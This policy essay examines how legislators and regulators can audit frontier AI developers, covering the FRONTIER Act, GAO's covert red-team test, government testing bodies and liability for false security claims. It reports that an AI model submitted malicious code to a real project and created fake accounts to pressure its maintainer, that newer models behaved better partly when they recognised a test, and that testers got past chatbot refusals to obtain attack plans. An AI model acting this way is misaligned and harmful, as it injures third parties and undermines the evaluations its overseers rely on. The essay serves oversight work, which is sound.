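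Developers seem to accept outside scrutiny most readily when they can set its terms. Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, but after the 2026 break-ins it promised METR eight weeks. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, but it limited what the Hugging Face investigators could examine. A legal duty to accept outside scrutiny would take away some of that control.

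### What Illinois and Congress would require

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. One law firm has pointed out that the state has no express right to the unredacted version, so state officials may see only the published one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of examination, and the largest developers would have to undergo both. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats.

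| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the company substantially follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
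| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months, and whenever the government asks |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | The Commerce Department licenses the verifier and writes the conflict-of-interest rules |
| What federal officials can see | A redacted report, though another clause appears to give them the full one | The full report and the material behind it |

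The bill is unclear about whether the Commerce Department's AI security chief can see the full compliance audit report. One clause entitles the official to a redacted report on request, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the official an unredacted copy. Congress could fix this in a sentence, and it should, because an official who can't see the redacted text can't tell whether the company had a good reason to hide it.

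Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the wording first. It would then have two weeks to respond. Brundage and colleagues prefer to let a company correct factual errors before the auditor finishes. That is fairer to the company, but it also gives it a chance to dispute more than the facts.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard for acceptable risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, because a warning protects them even if it is number 180 of 200. The Commerce Department could limit this by making verifiers rank their warnings.

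The threat to the licence matters more because the bill protects verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues also favour some protection, because small audit firms might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems, but only for auditors who follow established best practice. They also warn against leaving nobody liable. The bill would protect even a careless verifier, as long as it held a licence at the time.

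The sponsors say the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe, set clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action by September 9 beyond the bill's referral to two House committees in July. A week later, two Democrats, Reps. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, were urging House leaders to act on AI at once, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

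### Does the audit reward vague promises?

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its own promises, which is a serious weakness because vague promises are easier to keep. Suppose one developer promises that two managers will approve every copy of its weights and that outsiders will test each model for at least 200 hours, while another promises only to take appropriate measures. If the first developer misses one approval, an honest auditor has to report it. The second can do far less and get a clean report, because nobody can show that its measures were inappropriate. This gives the first developer a reason to make its promises vaguer the next year.

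Supporters answer that the auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied", so one missed approval needn't mean a bad result. They add that a developer that changed its framework significantly would have to publish a justification within 30 days, so the public could see when it had weakened a promise. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could require them to include numbers and dates.

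How well this works would depend on those requirements. The bill lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as protecting weights and deciding whether to release a model, but a developer can cover a subject without promising much. The list also omits the isolation of models under test, which failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, wanted to add isolation to the bill after the attack on Hugging Face.

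It would be better for someone to judge whether the framework is any good, as the licensed verifiers would. But their standard is vague too. The bill counts a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this standard would accept a 5% chance of $1 trillion in damage from a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. A verifier who wanted to approve a model could probably find enough benefits to justify it. A fixed limit on the chance of a catastrophe would leave verifiers less discretion.

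The size thresholds also leave a gap, because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure. A company that spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would need neither examination. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that may not prioritize releasing products.

An auditor could also discourage vagueness by stating in every public report how many of the developer's promises were too vague to check.

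### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

Cost isn't the main obstacle to independent audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At $1 million each, two AAL-2 audits a year would take about 0.06% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years.

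An auditor needs experts in AI, computer security and weapons who don't depend on the industry. Such people are scarce, and many of the best hold shares in the companies they would examine. The FRONTIER Act handles this shortage awkwardly. It would give the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licenses the first one with room for a client. The requirement would never take effect if no firm qualified, and a single qualifying firm would start the year for all of these developers, even though it might not be able to serve them all.

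Brundage and colleagues would ease the shortage of auditors by using academics, including graduate students, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. People with shares could help if they disclosed them, but couldn't lead an audit. It is probably sensible to begin with modest audits, since a law that requires more good auditors than exist will bring in bad ones. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

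An auditor barred from holding shares in a developer may still want that developer to hire it again, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own compliance auditors and verifiers. The Gujarat trial suggests a better arrangement, since auditors there reported far more honestly when they were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. The bill already makes large developers pay fees for a government register, so Congress could collect audit fees in the same way and have officials assign the auditors.

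Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere, and they ask for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often worry when a client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that charged a developer $1 million would need at least $6.7 million in total fees to stay under 15%, which is hard with so few developers to audit. The threshold might have to be higher for AI at first.

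Auditors' methods may also fall behind the models, because standards often take years to revise. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, a new model when it comes out, and filters continuously through automatic monitoring. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

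### What a public opinion should state

Most people will read only the summary. Brundage and colleagues want the full report to go to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compliance auditor would also have to disclose its methods, its conflicts of interest and everyone who took part, and the lead auditor would have to sign. A short opinion on an imaginary developer could read like this:

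> From March 1 to June 30 we examined how the company protects its model weights and tests its public models. This was a moderate-assurance audit, the second of four levels. It could have caught carelessness, but probably not a determined attempt to deceive us. We chose which records to read. The company refused to show us its contractors' traffic and gave no good reason, so we assume that the safeguards there are inadequate. Of the 45 promises in the company's safety framework, 11 were too vague to check, and the company had kept 31 of the other 34. We think that its defences would stop most criminal groups from stealing the weights, but not a foreign intelligence service. The company replaced its misuse filters on July 12, so our findings do not cover the new ones. We recommended six repairs. The company has made four, but it has not yet fixed the most serious problem, a shared password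 for the weight store. The company chose us and paid us $1.2 million, which is 9% of our income this year. It removed four passages from the public report, but the regulator has read them.

A reader with no training can understand every sentence of this opinion and could ask the company about most of them. It has no overall grade, because a single "pass" would hide the difference between withstanding a criminal group and withstanding a foreign intelligence service, and a company would advertise the pass.

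## What can overseers find out and enforce for themselves?

The first compulsory audits of AI developers, in Illinois, won't start until 2028. Congress already has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in the spring of 2026 GAO staff tested four AI platforms without telling the companies. Legislators and agencies can also act without testing, for example by hearing witnesses under oath and punishing false statements.

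### GAO's covert test

Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy. GAO's testers tried to get an attack plan out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. Every platform resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the testers got past each of them with common techniques.

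GAO's testing is better evidence than most hired red teams produce, because the companies did not choose the testers and could not prepare for the date. GAO also tested the version the public can buy, which is the one that matters if the worry is a malicious customer. Last spring, a developer that claimed its safeguards would stop such a customer was wrong.

The test is much weaker evidence about any single company than about the group. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the testers randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and tested it only once. If every platform could withstand half of such campaigns, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of all four failing, so the group is probably weaker than that. But a platform that could withstand 95% of campaigns might still have failed its only test by chance.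 GAO also hid which platform produced which plan, so a legislator can't use the report to compare the companies.

Other researchers have found large differences in how often chatbots give in to harmful requests. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 against the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. About one in three attacks produced harmful content. When all four chatbots were given the same request, Claude refused every version and Gemini supplied harmful content. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, a campaign group and CNN posed as users planning violence in late 2025, and chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time. Claude discouraged the violence in 76% of cases.

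Claude did well in both of those tests and still produced an attack plan for GAO. Both results can be true because a patient tester who needs only one success will eventually get a harmful answer from a model that usually refuses. An official choosing a chatbot for schools needs the rates from the tests, while one worried about a determined terrorist should pay more attention to GAO's result.

One company's defence shows how misleading a rate can be for that second purpose. GAO had sent the company's model more than 300 prompts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the company told GAO a third of the replies were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Those shares seem to account for every reply, yet the testers had obtained an attack plan. A few harmful replies may have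 been lost in rounding, since three replies are only 1% of 300, or the testers may have assembled the plan from replies that each looked harmless. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, answered that the testers had got what they were after, "so in this case, those safeguards didn't work".

### Were the plans new, and would they have worked?

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It considered the speed dangerous, because the platforms turned scattered information into a plan within hours, and GAO would have expected that to take weeks or months. The speedup is plausible, but all four of GAO's tests used AI, so nobody knows how long the same staff would have needed with a search engine and a library. How much the model added over other tools was also the central question about the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, and comparing the model with those tools would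 have helped answer it in both cases.

GAO did more to check whether the plans were workable. Its staff did their own research, watched the sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. The experts confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the grid attacks would have an effect. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the investigators also found mistakes on site visits, such as roads in the wrong place. Even with a feasible plan, an amateur would have to get the materials and follow the instructions without an accident or an arrest, and GAO could not test that.

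GAO warned that the time could differ from 12 hours depending on the topic and the user's experience. Without knowing how experienced GAO's testers were, a reader can't tell how long a beginner would need.

All four companies replied that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between the models. That objection has some merit, because the models had different tasks and one attempt each.

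GAO could easily test the claim of improvement. It finished its experiments in the spring and published in November, and the companies replaced or updated their models in between. GAO could repeat the four tests next spring, with some new prompts in case the companies have trained on the old ones, and report how many hours each platform withstood. It could give committees the companies' names in confidence. If a platform withstood eight hours of testing in 2026 and 80 hours in 2027, Congress would have much better evidence of progress than a letter from the company.

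### What government testers can see and publish

GAO had only the access of an ordinary customer. Two specialised government bodies see more, but the companies let them in voluntarily.

| | Access | Can it stop a release? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | No | Little, after officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its reports |
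| UK AISI | Models and safeguards before and after release, by agreement | No | General reports that often don't name the models, and summaries that developers write |
| GAO (US) | What any customer can buy | No | Full reports, with dangerous details and some names removed |

CAISI's agreements cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The public could once read some of its conclusions, such as a September 2025 comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause such reports while they carried out a new executive order. Sen. Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House calling for CAISI to start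 publishing again.

The pause may explain why the public heard CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. A testing body that can't publish is still useful to the officials it briefs, but not to state legislators or members of Congress who aren't briefed.

The executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that the order does not create a mandatory licence.

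So officially nobody in Washington can block a release under this system. But that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. The request would have been hard to refuse, because the Commerce Department's export controls had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI itself wants a formal one. In a strategy paper, it asked for mandatory CAISI testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder.

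### A lawsuit over the rules for testing

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but did not publish it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing, and that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to join.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and sued four agencies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to trust the administration to act fairly, because it has retaliated against AI companies before. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) also argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already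 going through the reviews and Congress might have to vote by September 30 on legal protections for GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides agreed on a narrower request. On October 30, however, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. The government claimed three exemptions from the Act, for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

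It is reasonable to keep the exact tests secret, but much harder to justify hiding which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly. The FDA publishes what it asks of medical device makers without publishing the makers' secrets. A congressional committee should ask to read the seven pages in confidence, because without them members can't tell whether a government review involved a month of attacks on the model or only a meeting.

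### The testers also need checking

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI found that no harm had resulted. It disclosed this incident and others on August 4.

In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the situation as a test, so an unknown part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called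 the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The testers bear some of the responsibility, since a model that can't reach the internet can't attack a stranger's project. UK AISI employs some of the world's best red-teamers, yet it ran this test with internet access. It deserves credit for publishing the replays, but a body that investigates itself has the same conflict of interest as a company that does. A British parliamentary committee could ask it the questions that members of Congress asked OpenAI: who approved the internet access, how long the attack went unnoticed, and whether anyone has searched the records of earlier tests. In the United States, GAO could examine CAISI in the same way.

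GAO's own work has a similar gap. Anthropic can't verify the findings, and outside readers can't see the prompts. GAO could let an independent expert read all the transcripts and publish a short opinion on whether they support its conclusions.

### Advice inside the legislature

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. Its staff explained the evidence and set out options without recommending one. Congress stopped funding it when a new majority was cutting the budget.

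Its 1983 study of lie detectors dealt with a problem much like that of AI security claims. Employers were using polygraphs to screen staff, relying on the word of the people who sold the service. The office found little scientific evidence that screening worked, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using it. The study probably helped, but trade unions had campaigned against the tests for years, and no one can say how members would have voted without the study. Most evidence that such offices change decisions is inconclusive in the same way.

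GAO, which set up a science and technology team in 2019, has taken over part of the work. It offers to brief members on its reports, help with oversight of particular technologies and advise on draft laws. In a short guide to the malicious use of generative AI, GAO lists questions for policymakers, including what is needed to reduce the risk as agencies and businesses build the technology into their systems. GAO doesn't answer these questions in the guide, so a member who wants an answer has to ask for more work.

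What GAO produces depends a lot on the request. Hassan wanted to know how people could misuse commercial tools, which GAO's staff could find out by trying it themselves. In March 2026, Rep. August Pfluger (2026), a Texas Republican, wrote to GAO about terrorists' use of AI, beginning with propaganda and recruitment. Testing a chatbot can't show how many people extremist groups have recruited.

When asked for evidence of its influence, GAO tends to point to executive agencies. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), told a Senate panel in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that agencies use GAO's work to improve their operations. The covert test has already affected Congress's plans. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of the first hearings will be on AI risks, according to Mascaro. But she had asked for the study, so she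 needed less persuading than her colleagues.

Advice can also come as a demonstration. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes a closed session the committee held in April 2026, where researchers showed members AI models without safety training. Members learned what an unrestricted model will do, but they couldn't learn whether any company's safeguards work, because extremists who use these models have no safeguards to get past.

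State legislatures face the same problem with smaller staffs. A report on chatbots published by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and noted that voluntary commitments by social media companies had mostly failed to prevent harm.

### Oaths, documents and insiders

Legislators don't need technical advice to put a witness under oath, but an oath helps most when the witness knows the answer. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders could have testified under oath that filters covered their contractors' traffic, and they would have been mistaken without lying. So it is more useful to ask what the witness did to find out. A prosecutor could disprove "my staff checked every route on March 3" but not "I believe all our traffic is filtered."

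Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. But outside administrative matters such as expense claims, the federal false-statements law covers only investigations or reviews that a committee or subcommittee has authorised. Answers to letters from individual members, such as Rep. Casar's to OpenAI and Anthropic, are probably not covered. A committee chair can make the same questions riskier to evade by sending them as part of a formal investigation, and can follow them with a subpoena.

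The best documents to demand are those that staff wrote before anyone knew there was a problem. A memo written after an incident may be accurate, but its writer knew that overseers would read it. If an engineer sent a message two months before the incident asking why the test machines could reach the internet, that message is much stronger evidence.

Outsiders often don't know that such a message exists, so overseers often depend on insiders to report it. A former director started the case against Illumina, which makes DNA-reading machines. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report serious dangers, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or a contractor's employee who noticed that the filters were off probably would not qualify, although other laws may help them. Legislators could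 widen the protection by changing a few words.

### When a security claim is itself an offence

An agency can often prove that a company's statement was false without proving that its product is insecure. The American company Evolv sold scanners to schools and stadiums and said that artificial intelligence let the scanners detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers. The FTC's complaint described a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. After the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half of its alarms were false.

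The FTC could see that without understanding the scanner's software. American advertising law also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim *before* making it, so the FTC can ask for the evidence the company had when it made the claim. If Evolv had no tests that supported its claims, the claims were deceptive regardless of what later tests found. The same request would work with an AI developer that calls a model "safe for general use".

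The penalty was mild. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to stop making unsupported claims and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The case against SolarWinds went worse for the government. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed in 2020. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief. A federal judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about the company's first reports of the attack and about its press releases and podcasts, which the judge found too general for investors to rely on. The judge let the SEC continue with its claims about a security statement on the company's website. That statement made specific claims about passwords and access to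 the company's systems, which internal messages seemed to contradict. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, without explaining in detail why.

The case failed, but the judge's distinction between general and specific claims is still useful. A false claim like "we require strong passwords" can lose a company a lawsuit, but "we take security seriously" is too vague for that. Companies have noticed, and their lawyers may now advise them to be vaguer. An overseer can counter this by asking for specific statements and treating a refusal as a bad sign.

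SB 53 goes further than either case because it is written for AI. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer is not liable for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

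Its first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was unclear. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other statement. A developer can probably defend itself by showing that it followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous promise, so the clause will do little until frameworks are more precise.

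### Europe's inspection powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and restrict their sale, even if the maker has made no false statement. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers or refusing access to a model. No American agency has a comparable set of powers over AI developers.

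The Commission has begun to use them. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a good legal argument, because the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the break-ins of 2026 outside the Commission's authority. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials of a product, not an accidental escape from a laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can inspect a model only after the most dangerous tests are over. To use its right of access well, the Commission will also need skilled staff who know what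 to look for.

### Nine questions for a developer

Anyone can ask the questions below, and a good answer to most of them is a number, a name or a date. The questions work best in a committee's formal investigation or a regulator's written demand, because a developer can then be punished for a false answer. The example answers are invented.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
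| Whom is this claim meant to stop, and whom is it not? | "Criminal groups with no inside help. We don't think we could stop a foreign intelligence service." | "We defend against the most sophisticated threats." |
| Which models, users and suppliers does the claim leave out? | "Models used inside the company, and two contractors. Here is the full list." | "All our public products are protected." |
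| What evidence did you have on the day you made the claim? | "These two reports, both finished a week earlier." | "Extensive testing", followed by a report dated later. |
| Who tried to prove you wrong, with what access, and for how long? | "Six people, 50 hours each. They could see the filters' decisions. We hired three teams, and you can read all three reports." | "Leading independent experts evaluated the model." |
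| When did someone last get through, and has the same team tried again? | "On May 4. We changed the filter, and the team got through again after 30 hours." | "We are constantly improving our safeguards." |
| How long did your last serious incident go unnoticed, and who noticed it? | "Eleven weeks. A customer told us." | "We responded within 90 minutes." |
| How often did a model exceed its permissions in the past year? | "Forty times in the 60% of records we have searched. We hid 20 invented cases in them, and the search found 17." | "We have seen no evidence of harm." |
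| What result would make you delay or withdraw a model, and who decides? | "This written limit. Our safety chief decides, and used it in March." | "We would never release an unsafe model." |
| Who will sign these answers, and what did that person check? | "Our head of security, who read the logs for the first seven answers and relied on staff for the eighth." | An unsigned letter from the public affairs office. |
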